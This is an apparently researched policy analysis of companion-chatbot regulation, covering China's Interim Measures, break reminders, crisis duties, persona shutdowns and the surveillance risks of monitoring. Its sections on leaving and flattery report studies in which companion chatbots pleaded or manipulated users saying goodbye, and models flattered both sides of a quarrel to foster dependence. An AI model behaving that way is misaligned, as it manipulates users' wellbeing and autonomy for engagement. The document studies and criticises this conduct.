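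The first part of this argument is well supported, since several studies have found that people form strong attachments to chatbots they know are machines. The claim that reminders could cause harm is more speculative. The evidence for the suggested ways a reminder could backfire is indirect, and the worst case is based on a single death.

They suggest that reminders might do less harm in less emotionally intense conversations, and call for research on when to send or pause them. Pausing reminders during intense conversations might be kinder, but it would require more observation than a fixed notice, because software would have to assess the user's mood to decide whether to show one.

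According to Michigan State University (2026), the two researchers also want studies of how best to word reminders and how reminders affect the growth of dependence. New York's law requiring repeated reminders had already been in force for three months when their paper appeared. Legislators seem to have chosen reminders because they sounded sensible, before anyone had shown that they reduce dependence.

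### Reminding users of the time

Sofi (2026) points out in *What China's Emotional AI Rules Get Right About Chatbot Design* that a break reminder needs only a timer. China's final rules call for one every two hours, so an inspector could run a scripted conversation for just over four hours and check that two reminders appear.

Sofi thinks these reminders break the state of absorption that leads to over-reliance, and so threaten the way companies make money. The closest evidence from another product is discouraging. TikTok tested a prompt that appeared after teenagers had spent an hour on the app, and their average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to internal figures that NPR reported in 2024. A pop-up might interrupt a conversation with a companion more effectively than it interrupts scrolling through videos, or it might be easier to ignore when someone is waiting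 for a reply from a character they love.

Sofi hopes that China will supply the missing data. But every provider there had to start showing reminders on 15 July 2026, so there is no group of Chinese users without them for comparison. Regulators could still learn something, using only totals, by having companies randomly vary the wording or timing of reminders between accounts and publish the average effect on use.

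### Letting users leave

Article 19 of the Interim Measures requires providers to give users an easy way to exit. When a user asks to stop by closing a window, speaking or typing a keyword, the provider must stop the service promptly and may not continue the conversation to keep the user there. An inspector can check compliance by trying each method. This check matters most on a smart speaker, which has no window to close.

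The Chinese rule addresses a common practice. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports a test in which simulated users said goodbye 1,200 times across six apps and received manipulative replies about 37 percent of the time. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none, so a company can evidently build a companion that doesn't manipulate users when they try to leave.

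In three sets of real conversations, between 11.5 and 23 percent included a farewell from the user, but more than half of the longest ones did. Manipulative farewells are therefore most likely to reach the people who use companions most.

Experiments with 3,300 American adults then tested whether the tactics work. Manipulative replies increased activity after a goodbye by as much as 14 times, but people normally do almost nothing at that point, so a few extra messages make a large multiple. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, kept participants talking. Participants also said they were more likely to abandon the app and to speak badly of it. The experiments did not study people talking with a companion they had known for a year, and they measured a few more minutes of conversation rather than dependence.

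Even so, the evidence is much better for this design duty than for reminders. The experiments tested conduct very similar to what the law forbids, and an inspector can repeat the audit cheaply. If 300 test goodbyes produce no plea to stay, the true rate is very probably below 1 percent, since a chatbot that pleaded in 1 percent of goodbyes would pass such a test only about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

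### Flattery and attachment

Article 8 forbids providers from pandering to users so much that they become dependent, but it doesn't define how much is too much. A tester can measure flattery by describing the same quarrel to a chatbot twice, once from each side, and checking whether it tells both people they were right. When Myra Cheng and colleagues did this in *ELEPHANT* (2025), the models they tested sided with both people in 48 percent of cases.

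*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Participants who talked to a flattering model became more certain that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again, which gives companies a commercial reason to leave flattery in.

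A friendly persona can increase use even without manipulation. In a field experiment on a working chatbot platform, *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) found that a persona designed to seem like a friend raised the number of sessions by about 7 percent and total time by about 11 percent. Among users who had come to socialise, the number of exchanges rose by 17 to 18 percent. These increases don't establish dependence, because some users may simply have enjoyed a better product.

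Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues came closer to measuring dependence in *Neural Steering Vectors Reveal Dose and Exposure-Dependent Impacts of Human-AI Relationships* (2025). They altered a model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly, then ran randomised trials with 3,532 people. Over four weeks, people assigned to the relationship-seeking versions enjoyed them less and less but grew more attached. Moderately relationship-seeking models had the strongest effect. A month of use did not discernibly improve participants' psychological or social health.

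A smaller trial points the other way. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games every day for 21 days. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and a four-week follow-up found the word games more habit-forming. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reasonably concludes that this result complicates the idea that companions are inherently addictive. But the participants had not sought out a companion, and if severe dependence is nearly as rare as OpenAI's figures suggest, probably none of the 183 would develop it.

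The two trials are compatible, because an ordinary companion may have little effect on most people while certain design choices make attachment more likely. Regulators can test for those choices, though an American law that limited warmth or flattery would face a constitutional challenge. Sofi warns that even a rule requiring a chatbot to stop replying empathetically when it detects distress might count as viewpoint discrimination.

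### Crisis messages, deletion and notice of closure

An inspector can check crisis information by typing suicidal messages, some direct and some indirect, and calling the number that appears. Sofi describes two ways the usual system fails. A user can word their distress so that the filter misses it, and a chatbot that has agreed with everything for an hour is poorly suited to challenge a suicidal person's reasoning the way a therapist would. A test should therefore include a long, friendly conversation before the crisis and score the whole reply, not just whether it includes a hotline.

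Deletion is harder to verify from outside. Article 16 lets users copy and delete their conversations. An inspector can tell a companion an invented story, delete the chat and ask about it a week later. If the companion's answer includes details from the story, the company has broken the rule. Even if it doesn't, the text may still be in a backup or a training set. Officials could search the company's systems on site for the invented story, and that search would reveal only what the inspector had written.

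Anyone can check whether a provider gave notice that a service was closing, since it has to tell its users. Article 20 requires providers to announce a closure in advance, or promptly if they couldn't do so beforehand. It sets no minimum notice period.

The way a companion leaves may matter as well as the timing. Knox and colleagues compare two endings for the Tamagotchi, the digital pet of the 1990s. Neglected pets died, which upset the children who owned them, while some well-kept pets grew up, found a partner and moved away. A similarly happy ending for an AI companion might cause less grief, though nobody has tested this on chatbot users.

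### The withdrawal of user-made personas in July 2026

Chinese users got short notice when companies shut down their chatbot personas. Tencent's assistant Yuanbao retired its personas on 30 June 2026. In early July, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen (also called Qianwen) announced that theirs would end on 15 July, the day the Interim Measures took effect. Just Security puts the notice at ten days, although the companies had known the final rules since April. Doubao had roughly 345 million monthly users in March and Qwen about 166 million. Only some of these users had made a persona, but some of the personas imitated dead relatives or had been a user's partner for two years.

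News reports often called the personas "AI agents", as Chen (2026) does in *Are we human?*. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026) explains that they were characters for role-play, language practice and writing scenes, not software that shops or books tickets. Both people who practised English with a character and people who were in love with one lost them.

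*Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) reports that Doubao let users view and export their conversations until 15 October, after which it would permanently delete the data. Qwen told users to save what they wanted before the shutdown.

It's unclear how far the Measures caused the withdrawals. They forbid virtual partners only for minors and don't ban user-made personas for adults. Doubao's notice cited a "product adjustment". Liu Dingding, an internet commentator whom Ma and Zhang interviewed, thought the companies wanted both to comply and to spend less on a service that earned little. The timing strongly suggests that the rules played some part. But ByteDance kept its dedicated companion app, Maoxiang, open and sent Doubao's users there. Meeting the new duties may have been cheaper on one specialised app than on an assistant with hundreds of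 millions of users.

Companies could carry out the withdrawal without identifying dependent users or children. In that sense it was the least intrusive control of all, and it also protected children who had lied about their age. But it affected everyone, including adults whom the rules would have let keep their companions. It may even have increased identification, since several of the chatbots that gained users from Doubao and Qwen then began to ask for ID.

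### What users wrote on RedNote

In *When AI Companions Disappear*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied reactions on RedNote (Xiaohongshu), a Chinese social network. They collected 4,035 posts with images from 10 April to 10 August and used a language model to pick out 1,556 that seemed relevant. They sampled 120 of these and closely read the 89 that were still online, along with 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies.

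Some users kept their old accounts in case the companion came back. Others copied its description and their conversation history to a new service, or tried to rebuild it with a model on their own computer. A saved history often wasn't enough, because the rebuilt companion might not bring up shared memories, or might use the same affectionate words in a way that felt cold. One person, in the researchers' paraphrase, felt they had lost their lover a second time. Others recognised the rebuilt companion as the one they had known.

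Some users blamed the regulators. Others noticed that Maoxiang was still running and suspected ByteDance of using the rules as an excuse to move people to a product that made money. A few wanted to flood Maoxiang with bad reviews, but its users objected because they had companions there too.

Users suggested time reminders, stronger protection for minors, longer notice and full exports of their data. One wrote that many people would have accepted identity verification or a reasonable charge if they could have kept their companions. That user, at least, would have given up some privacy to keep a companion.

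The study can't show how common any of these views were. Its search terms included "AI lover" and "opposition to AI-agent removal", which favoured attached and angry users, and people who didn't much care had little reason to post. Some commenters may never have had a companion. Fourteen of the 34 posts sampled from after the shutdown had disappeared before the researchers could collect the discussions, and the study ended two months before Doubao's deletion date. No one measured users' wellbeing before and after, so the posts are evidence of grief but not of lasting harm, and they can't show whether some dependent users eventually benefited. Just Security mentions parents who were relieved.

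### The rules by observation level

The table sorts the main rules as of December 2026 by what someone must see to enforce them. Where it lists no data holder, the regulator can check the rule with its own test account or a public document.

| Duty | What must be observed | Level | Who holds the data | Does the state need access? | In force in China and a democracy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say that the chatbot is a machine | The chatbot's messages | 0 | Nobody | No | Yes: China, California, New York |
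| Remind users to take a break | Length of a session | 1 | Provider | No | Yes, but in California only for known minors |
| Let users leave without manipulation | Replies to test goodbyes | 0 | Nobody | No | China only; Oregon and Washington limit some tactics towards minors from 2027 |
| Limit flattery | Replies to test questions | 0 | Nobody | No | China only |
| Show crisis information | Messages in a session | 1 | Provider | No | Yes: China requires urging users to seek help; American states require referrals |
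| Delete conversations on request | Records of one account | 1 | Provider | No | Yes: China, the EU |
| Give notice before closure | The notice | 0 | Nobody | No | China; elsewhere general consumer law may apply |
| Prevent content that encourages suicide | Answers to test questions | 0 | Nobody | No | Yes: China, California |
| Follow core socialist values | Training data and test answers | 0 | Provider | No | China only |
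| Warn users who seem over-dependent | One account over time | 1 | Provider | No | China only |
| Keep certain features from minors | The user's age | 1 or 2 | Provider or age-check company | Not to the chats, though its records may supply proof of age | Yes, in different forms: China, Australia |
| Call a guardian or emergency contact | Messages and a contact's details | 2 | Provider | No | China only; OpenAI alerts linked parents voluntarily |
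| Register users' real identities | Legal identity | 2 or 3 | Provider, phone company or state | Its records confirm identity | China; South Korea for games |
| Report dangerous users to the police | Messages and identity | 3 | Provider, then police | Yes | Not required by the Interim Measures; Canada's bill provides for guidelines |
| Do not induce dependence | The product, or its users | 0 if tested on the product, 1 if on users | Nobody, or provider | No | China only in this general form |

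A rule with a low level can still do harm. The duty to follow core socialist values needs no user data, but it restricts what everyone can read. Any regulator could run the tests for flattery and manipulative farewells. The gaps next to them in the last column reflect legislators' choices and, in the United States, the First Amendment, so the column doesn't show what a democracy could do.

### Keeping a feature from minors only

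If a ban covers only minors, companies can avoid having to learn every user's age by removing the feature for everybody. Adam's Law gives Californian operators that choice from July 2027, and Australia's codes have a similar effect.

The more precisely a rule singles out minors, the more someone has to know about users. Yuan and colleagues describe how the Chinese app Xingye kept its companions available to adults. Its minor mode requires a guardian's details, offers fewer characters and restricts access between 10 pm and 6 am. Adults lose nothing, but the app has to tell them apart from children. Doubao withdrew its personas from adults as well as minors, so it didn't need to know which users were which.

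Legislators can soften the trade-off by banning for everyone only the features that harm children most and benefit adults least. Few adults would miss a companion chatbot's pleas to stay, so a ban on pleading can cover all users without an age check. Many adults value a virtual partner, so for that feature an age check that doesn't reveal the user's name is probably less intrusive than a ban.

An inspector can register as a 15-year-old and confirm that the virtual partners disappear, but this doesn't show how many real 15-year-olds pass as adults. To find out, regulators could recruit teenagers, with their parents' permission, to try to pass as adults, a method they already use for alcohol and tobacco.

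### Testing whether a chatbot induces dependence

The ban on inducing dependence is the hardest rule to classify because it concerns both what a product does and what happens to a person. A regulator who started with users would have to identify the dependent ones, wrongly flagging some people along the way, and then show that the chatbot had caused their dependence. Causation would be hard to show for a lonely man who talks to a companion chatbot for six hours a day, because he may have been lonely before he started using it.

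A regulator can avoid most surveillance of users by testing the chatbot itself. It lists forbidden behaviours, such as pleading when a user says goodbye or acting abandoned, and counts them in test conversations. Companies know in advance what they must change, and nobody reads users' messages. However, a chatbot can avoid everything on the list and still be hard to give up because it is kind and always available. It's doubtful that a government should forbid those qualities.

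Company documents are another source of evidence. Article 10 forbids providers to make dependence a goal of their service, and such goals show up in product plans, staff bonuses and the metrics managers watch. Sofi notes that a three-hour conversation at two in the morning looks like a success on a company's dashboard. Regulators in democracies can ask companies for this kind of information too, as the US Federal Trade Commission did in 2025.

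For a feature that isn't on the list, the regulator could require an experiment. The company would give the feature to some volunteers, chosen at random, and withhold it from the rest. After several months, it would compare the two groups' answers to a questionnaire about sleep, friendships and reliance on the chatbot. This would measure harm much better than counting hours, but it would be slow, and detecting rare harms would require very large groups. A sensible law would therefore rely mainly on the list and keep the general ban for companies whose own documents show that they meant to hook people.

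### People in acute danger and the threat of lawsuits

Design duties have a serious gap because they don't require anyone to contact a suicidal user's family. A chatbot can be honest, let users leave freely and show the right phone number, but a man who has decided to kill himself can close the message. An app could show a button that calls a friend he has chosen, but he might not press it. An emergency call under Article 13 might work for him where a well-designed product fails.

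The usual reply is that liability can fill part of the gap. If a company has to pay when its carelessness contributes to a death, it has a reason to look for dangers that no legislator listed. Sofi suggests holding companies to a duty of care through product liability law and offering some legal protection to those that adopt safeguards such as usage reminders. Lawsuits also involve much less surveillance than monitoring, because the court examines one person's conversations after the harm, usually in a case the family brought.

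How strong the incentive is depends on how often companies actually pay. A company that thinks only about money will buy a safeguard if

cost of the safeguard < damages it would prevent × chance of having to pay them.

Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million a year and would prevent one death, for which a court would award $20 million. The company would buy it if every family sued and won, but not if only one in five did, because the expected payment would then be $4 million. Suicide has many causes, so families may find it hard to prove that a chatbot was one of them. An adult who has merely lost touch with friends would find it even harder to prove a loss that a court could put a price on.

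Character.AI shows that lawsuits can change a company's behaviour, but also that the changes can include more monitoring. It and Google settled several families' cases in January 2026. By then Character.AI had improved its detection of self-harm, referred more users to crisis services and barred minors from open-ended chats. Sofi objects that the product is still built to keep people talking, which adults are also vulnerable to. The company also observes users more than before, because it examines messages more closely to detect self-harm and checks ages to enforce the bar on minors. Liability leaves the company to decide how much monitoring it needs, and fear of a jury may lead it to monitor heavily.

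Protecting companies from lawsuits if they use approved safeguards could limit that pressure, provided the law made clear that they need not read everyone's conversations to qualify. But legislators would have to choose the safeguards carefully. A company that earned protection by showing a break reminder would have little reason to find out whether the reminder worked. Neither lawsuits nor protection from them would much affect a small developer abroad with no assets to seize. Banning its app from app stores would probably do more.

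## Whether protective monitoring makes surveillance normal

A company that monitors its users closely, whether to obey a law or to avoid a lawsuit, creates records that other people may want. Critics often warn that such monitoring will make surveillance normal. Hannaford (2026), writing for the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal advocacy group, argues that regulating AI companies in response to the Tumbler Ridge shooting would "normalize routine government access to private communications".

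This warning combines four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Function creep: people put records gathered for safety to other uses | Documented cases of reuse |
| Acceptance: people get used to being watched | The same survey question, repeated over several years |
| Silence: people say less when watched | Experiments, or changes in behaviour after people learn of monitoring |
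| Copying: governments adopt one another's monitoring rules | Laws that borrow from an earlier foreign law |

Evidence that people hold back when they are watched can count against the claim that they have accepted surveillance, because people who had fully accepted it would have less reason to hold back.

### How the argument works

The argument usually runs as follows:

1. Protecting people from serious harm justifies a first monitoring system.
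2. Once that system exists, using it for something else costs little.
3. The safeguards on the system weaken over time.
4. A system that people accepted for one purpose therefore ends up serving purposes they would have rejected.

Textbooks often list slippery slope arguments like this one as fallacies because people who make them seldom explain why each step would lead to the next. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh gave some explanations in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003). One is that the first step can lower the cost of the next. A city that has already paid for street cameras to catch dangerous drivers can add face recognition fairly cheaply, so councillors who would never have bought the whole system may vote for the addition. Another is that a law can change attitudes, because some people infer that whatever it permits must be acceptable.

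Someone who likes the first system but dreads the later use should oppose the first system if

benefit of the first system < harm of the later use × increase in its probability.

The increase is the probability of the later use with the first system minus its probability without it. If the police could obtain the same conversations anyway, a new safety rule adds little to the risk. If the later use would do ten times as much harm as the first system does good, the first system does more expected harm than good once it raises the probability of the later use by more than 10 percentage points. Three uncertain steps, each with even odds, would exceed that threshold at 12.5 percent (0.5³), while a fourth would lower the figure to about 6 percent.

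Bert-Jaap Koops adds in *The Concept of Function Creep* (2021) that function creep is a change people barely notice, which is why they object when they discover it. On this view, a parliament that openly votes to extend a monitoring system isn't engaging in function creep, though the result may be just as bad.

Chatbot monitoring is easy to reuse for other purposes. A company that detects suicidal messages with a language model and written instructions could rewrite the instructions to find people planning a protest. It is much harder to show that safeguards weaken over time.

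### Health codes, contact tracing and crisis texts

The best-documented Chinese case of reuse involves the health codes that controlled people's movements during the COVID-19 pandemic. In June 2022, people who couldn't withdraw their savings from several rural banks in Henan province travelled to its capital, Zhengzhou, to protest. Many found that their codes had turned red, which normally meant a risk of infection and barred them from public transport. An official inquiry found that local officials had given 1,317 depositors red codes, and the city punished five of the officials.

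Singapore's government had promised to use data from its contact-tracing app, TraceTogether, only to trace infections. In January 2021 it admitted that the police could obtain the data under ordinary criminal procedure and had already done so in a murder case. Parliament then passed a law limiting police use to seven categories of serious crime.

German law prohibited police from using contact-tracing data. Police in Mainz investigating a man's fatal fall outside a restaurant got it anyway, after the local health office simulated an infection to release the guest list from an app called Luca. They contacted 21 potential witnesses, and prosecutors apologised when journalists found out.

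Officials in all three countries reused protective data within about two years of starting to collect it, so function creep doesn't require an authoritarian government. But the limits affected what happened next. The German misuse was plainly illegal and reached few people, and Singapore passed a law to replace the promise it had broken. The Henan depositors had to rely on publicity and the government's embarrassment.

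Private organisations reuse sensitive data too. Crisis Text Line, an American charity that counsels suicidal people by text message, shared anonymised conversations with a company it had founded to make customer service software. The charity stopped within days of Politico reporting this in January 2022.

### Police and court demands for chat logs

OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) states that the company discloses users' data to governments only in response to valid legal process, or if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. The figures below come from OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for late 2024 and for late 2025, and from its *Trust & transparency* page for 2026. "Content" means what users and the chatbot wrote.

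| Period | Requests without content | Requests for content | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

Requests for content rose elevenfold in eighteen months. ChatGPT's weekly users roughly tripled over about the same period, from 300 million to more than 900 million, so requests per user rose nearly fourfold. They are still rare, at about one per 6 million weekly users over six months. In late 2025, OpenAI disclosed data for 62 of the 75 content requests but only one of the ten emergency requests.

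The company volunteers far more than governments ask for. In the first half of 2026 it sent NCMEC 126,597 reports of child sexual abuse material, or about 870 for every government request for content. The screening exists to find and report such material, so these reports aren't function creep.

heise online's *Precedent* describes the first known American order of its kind. A suspect who ran a dark web site had shared some harmless ChatGPT prompts, including one about Sherlock Holmes meeting Q from Star Trek. Homeland Security staff used the prompts to demand the matching account's other conversations, along with the user's name, address and payment data. heise online calls this a "reverse" request, but Stanford CIS (2025), a centre for internet law, notes that the warrant was limited to one specific user. A true "reverse prompt warrant" would make OpenAI identify everyone who had typed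 a certain thing. Many judges have approved similar warrants for search engine keywords, and Bloomberg Government's *Data Privacy Court Case Highlights Compliance Queries in AI Age* (2026) calls AI records "natural targets" for them.

The law may be moving away from treating surveillance as normal. In June 2026 the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie v. United States*, a case about warrants that identify suspects by searching everyone who was in a certain place. *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (Suarez and Mieczkowski 2026) argues that the decision undercuts the government's main argument about chat logs, that people give up their privacy by typing into a company's system. The decision doesn't mention AI, so lower courts still have to decide how it applies to chatbots.

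Limits on police access to chat logs don't stop private litigants from getting them. Notebookcheck's *Court ruling against OpenAI* reports that a New York court ordered the company to give about 20 million chat logs, with identifying details removed, to lawyers for news publishers in a copyright dispute. From May to September 2025, an earlier order in the same dispute had required OpenAI to keep conversations that users had deleted. Still, a Washington Post review cited by TechSpot found chatbot conversations in only 12 public cases over two years.

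None of these demands depended on a protective rule, because the companies already had the chats. A protective rule increases the risk only through what it adds, such as a verified name, a longer retention period or a label. Labels may be the most dangerous addition, because a lawyer in a custody dispute can ask for a stored crisis flag instead of reading years of a mother's conversations to find the night she talked about suicide.

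### Canada's Bill C-22

Canada's lawful-access bill, C-22, would make some of these records easier to obtain. When the government introduced the bill in March, Global News' *AI regulation and Canadians’ privacy in wake of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reported that it would let police go through a court to request subscriber information from foreign companies such as OpenAI. The bill would not require companies to report users. The public safety minister, Gary Anandasangaree, said it was "not about surveillance of Canadians going on about their daily lives".

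The bill would also let the government require electronic service providers to keep metadata, which includes when and where someone used an account but not what they wrote. Hannaford thinks the definition of a provider is broad enough to include AI companies. The House of Commons passed the bill in June after the government cut off debate, according to Global News' *Liberals dismiss ‘tinfoil hat’ privacy fears as lawful access bill passes*. The Dispute Index's *Canada Bill C-22* (2026) notes that the House's version limits retention to six months.

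In November a Senate committee added a requirement that the obligations be "necessary and proportionate", which several police groups had opposed (Geist, 2026, *No Compromise*). But it refused to limit retention to metadata that companies already collect. The government's first lawful-access bill, C-2, contained no metadata retention (Geist, 2026, *Doubling Down on Metadata*), but one senator now described retaining data as "the whole purpose of this legislation". The Senate passed the bill 58 to 6 on 3 December and sent it back to the House.

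The history of C-22 is mixed evidence on whether safeguards weaken. The government added a major power between its first bill and its second, but Parliament then narrowed the second bill. Politicians debated the power openly and its purpose was always law enforcement, so adding it wasn't function creep in Koops's sense.

The greater risk is how it might combine with Bill C-34, which would require chatbots to detect users in crisis. If a chatbot interrupted a suicidal user, whether the record of that interruption counted as metadata would probably depend on regulations or ministerial orders that don't exist yet.

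### Whether people come to accept monitoring

Surveys do not yet show that people are getting used to monitored chats. *The push to regulate chatbots after Tumbler Ridge is raising privacy fears* (Osman, 2026) cites a Leger poll from August 2025 in which 83 percent of Canadians worried about their privacy when it came to AI. An earlier survey for Canada's privacy commissioner found that 62 percent thought the government respected their privacy rights, but only 40 percent thought businesses did. Canadians may therefore object less to a public body reading flagged chats than privacy campaigners expect. However, each survey covers only one point in time, and people who worry about their privacy may use a chatbot anyway.

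Repeated polls on another kind of surveillance show acceptance falling. After Edward Snowden disclosed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) in June 2013, the Pew Research Center asked Americans whether they approved of the agency's collection of phone and internet data. Approval fell from 50 percent that July to 40 percent in January 2014, as people learned more about the program.

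In an experiment in China, Xu Xu, Genia Kostka and Xun Cao surveyed 750 college students about the social credit system and told some of them that the state could use it for repression. Those students supported the system significantly less than the others did. Telling students that it maintained social order didn't raise support. People may therefore approve of a monitoring system partly because they don't know about its other uses, especially where the state censors the news.

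In *From Chat Control to Robot Control*, Akalin and Giaretta (2026) think citizens have already grown used to cameras in streets and on public transport, and fear that monitoring will spread to care robots at home. Their claim about cameras is plausible, but a street camera doesn't record what someone confides in private, as chat monitoring can. To find out whether people are getting used to monitored chats, researchers would have to ask the same question every year, starting before most companies introduce the monitoring.

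### Whether people say less

There is better evidence that surveillance silences people. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) counted monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and dirty bombs, from January 2012 to August 2014. Views had been rising until Snowden's disclosures, then suddenly fell by roughly 20 to 30 percent, depending on the measure, and did not start rising again. Articles on less sensitive subjects showed no comparable fall.

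Page-view counts can't show why people avoided the articles, and interest in terrorism rises and falls with the news. Still, the timing and the comparison articles make fear of surveillance the most likely explanation. The study is more than ten years old, though, and it concerns reading, whereas users confide in companion chatbots.

An experiment by Gale Lucas and colleagues (2014) tested something closer to a companion chatbot. People answered personal questions from an animated interviewer on a screen. The researchers told some of them that a computer controlled the interviewer and others that a person did. Those who believed it was a computer reported less fear of disclosing things and showed sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to open up. The experiment did not test alerts to parents or the police, which might well frighten people more than a human operator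 does.

American schools often buy monitoring software to detect self-harm, a purpose similar to that of the chatbot rules. In a 2021 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, 58 percent of students agreed that they did not share their true thoughts online because they knew someone might be monitoring them. The survey relies on students' reports of their own behaviour, so the true effect could be larger or smaller.

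Some users of companion chatbots already hold things back. Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users, mostly of Replika, in early 2025. Many confided in their companion more readily than in friends, but they also knew that a company ran it, and some kept their deepest secrets to themselves. Fifteen interviews can't show how common this is, or how much more users would withhold if the company could alert someone.

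The size of that effect could decide whether an escalation duty saves lives. Let h be the share of suicidal users who get help after confiding in a chatbot that only shows a hotline, and H the share who get help if the company also calls a relative. If a fraction q of users stop confiding because of the calls, and get no help, the calls do more good than harm only when

(1 − q) × H > h, or q < 1 − h/H.

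Suppose, as an invented example, that the calls raised the share of users who get help from 10 to 15 percent. They would be worthwhile as long as fewer than a third of users stopped confiding in the chatbot. Nobody has measured this share, q, for chatbots. Researchers could estimate it using embarrassing but safe topics, such as debt, by telling a random half of volunteers that the company might contact someone.

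### Chat Control and rules that spread abroad

"Chat Control" is the nickname of an EU regulation against child sexual abuse that the European Commission proposed in May 2022. Under the original proposal, authorities could have ordered messaging services to scan everyone's messages, including encrypted ones. The Council, which represents the member states, dropped those orders from its position in late 2025. The proposal covers communication between people, so it probably doesn't apply to conversations with a chatbot, though Akalin and Giaretta argue that it could cover robots through which patients talk to relatives.

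A temporary exemption from EU privacy rules has let companies voluntarily scan unencrypted messages since 2021. Lawmakers extended it in 2024. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending it again, according to its *Child sexual abuse online* (2026), and the exemption lapsed on 3 April. The EU revived it in July. The new version runs until April 2028 and excludes end-to-end encrypted messages.

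The Council and the Commission now want to make voluntary scanning permanent, according to Reuter (2026) in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (roughly, "civil society warns of expanding surveillance"). Parliament prefers mandatory searches that target suspects. A leaked proposal from Ireland, which chairs the Council, would remove the explicit protection for encrypted messages. The German Bar Association fears that this would let companies scan messages on people's devices before they are encrypted. Breyer (2026) reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists have signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning. The next negotiating session is on 8 December.

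Chat Control is better evidence that temporary monitoring can become permanent than that countries copy one another. Bill C-22 is the clearest example of copying. A Canadian senator defended its decryption clause by saying it follows an American law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, and asked why Canada should demand less of technology companies than the United States does. But *I Obviously Believe It Can* (Geist, 2026) explains that the American law covers telecommunications carriers and expressly excludes messaging services, while the Canadian bill includes them. The bill therefore lacks one of the main limits on the American power.

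No country appears to have copied China's Interim Measures, which have been in force for less than five months. Vietnam has rules that resemble older Chinese ones. Since December 2024 it has required social networks to verify accounts by phone number or ID, and it limits how long minors may play online games. The resemblance doesn't prove that Vietnam copied China, and the Vietnamese rules don't deal with companion chatbots.

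California and New York had adopted break reminders before the CAC published its draft, so if anyone borrowed the idea, it was probably China. Governments can also arrive at similar powers separately. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) notes that China's Counter-Terrorism Law requires internet companies to help the authorities decrypt data, but the Canadian senators who wanted a similar power cited the United States.

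### The case for allowing some monitoring

Taylor Owen, who advises the Canadian government on online safety, told Osman that companies already monitor people's conversations without regulation. "We just don't know how and by whom and under what terms," he said. A law could therefore reduce surveillance by restricting what companies do with the results.

The revived EU exemption works partly in this way. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) allows scanning only to find child sexual abuse and requires companies to delete what they find within 12 months. Companies must also publish their error rates every year, which no chatbot company has to do for its detection of suicidal users.

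Akalin and Giaretta describe how such a law can backfire. The Chat Control proposal would make companies assess the risk that remains after they have taken precautions. Some risk always remains because no detector is perfect, so regulators can always ask for more scanning. Legislators could avoid this by defining how much scanning is enough. Bill C-34's safety plans could create the same pressure if the Commission treated every missed crisis as a reason to demand more monitoring.

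Democracies have also ended monitoring systems, as South Korea did with its real-name law. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that had made phone and internet companies keep everyone's metadata for at least six months. The US Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2015. Even China closed its national travel code in December 2022, and the city of Wuxi announced three months later that it had deleted more than a billion items of pandemic data. Safeguards don't inevitably weaken, but in the democratic cases a court or a legislature had the power to stop the monitoring.

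Refusing all monitoring also harms people. When EU privacy rules first applied to messaging services in December 2020, Facebook stopped scanning private messages there. Reports to NCMEC concerning the EU fell by 58 percent over the next 18 weeks. In March 2026 the head of Europol, the EU's police agency, expressed "grave concerns" about the coming lapse, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*. Many reports lead nowhere, but some identify children who are still being abused.

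That argument is weaker for chatbots. Software that matches known abuse images compares a file with a list and rarely makes mistakes, but a detector of dependence or suicidal intent has to interpret ambiguous words.

### Limits on reuse

A protective law can list the permitted uses of the data and ban all others. Germany had such a law, and the police and the health office in Mainz broke it together, so a ban like this offers little protection by itself. It does give victims grounds to sue, and it would deter police more if courts refused to admit evidence obtained by breaking it.

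Short retention protects people even from officials who ignore the law. If a company collects records at a steady rate, deleting them after 30 days instead of a year reduces what it holds at any time by about 92 percent. *Three Fixes for Lawful Access* (Geist 2026) proposes a 30-day limit for Bill C-22 if Parliament won't remove metadata retention altogether. The House's maximum is six months, which is also the minimum time that China's Cybersecurity Law requires companies to keep network logs. But a court can suspend deletion, as happened to OpenAI in the copyright case. People are safer if the company never creates the records, for instance because detection happens on the user's phone.

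Warrants protect well against searches made out of curiosity and fishing expeditions if each one names a suspect. EFF argues that bulk orders often don't, and urges chatbot companies to resist them. Many judges have approved reverse warrants for search terms, so legislators would do better to ban reverse searches of chatbot conversations. Warrant requirements also don't cover data that companies hand over voluntarily.

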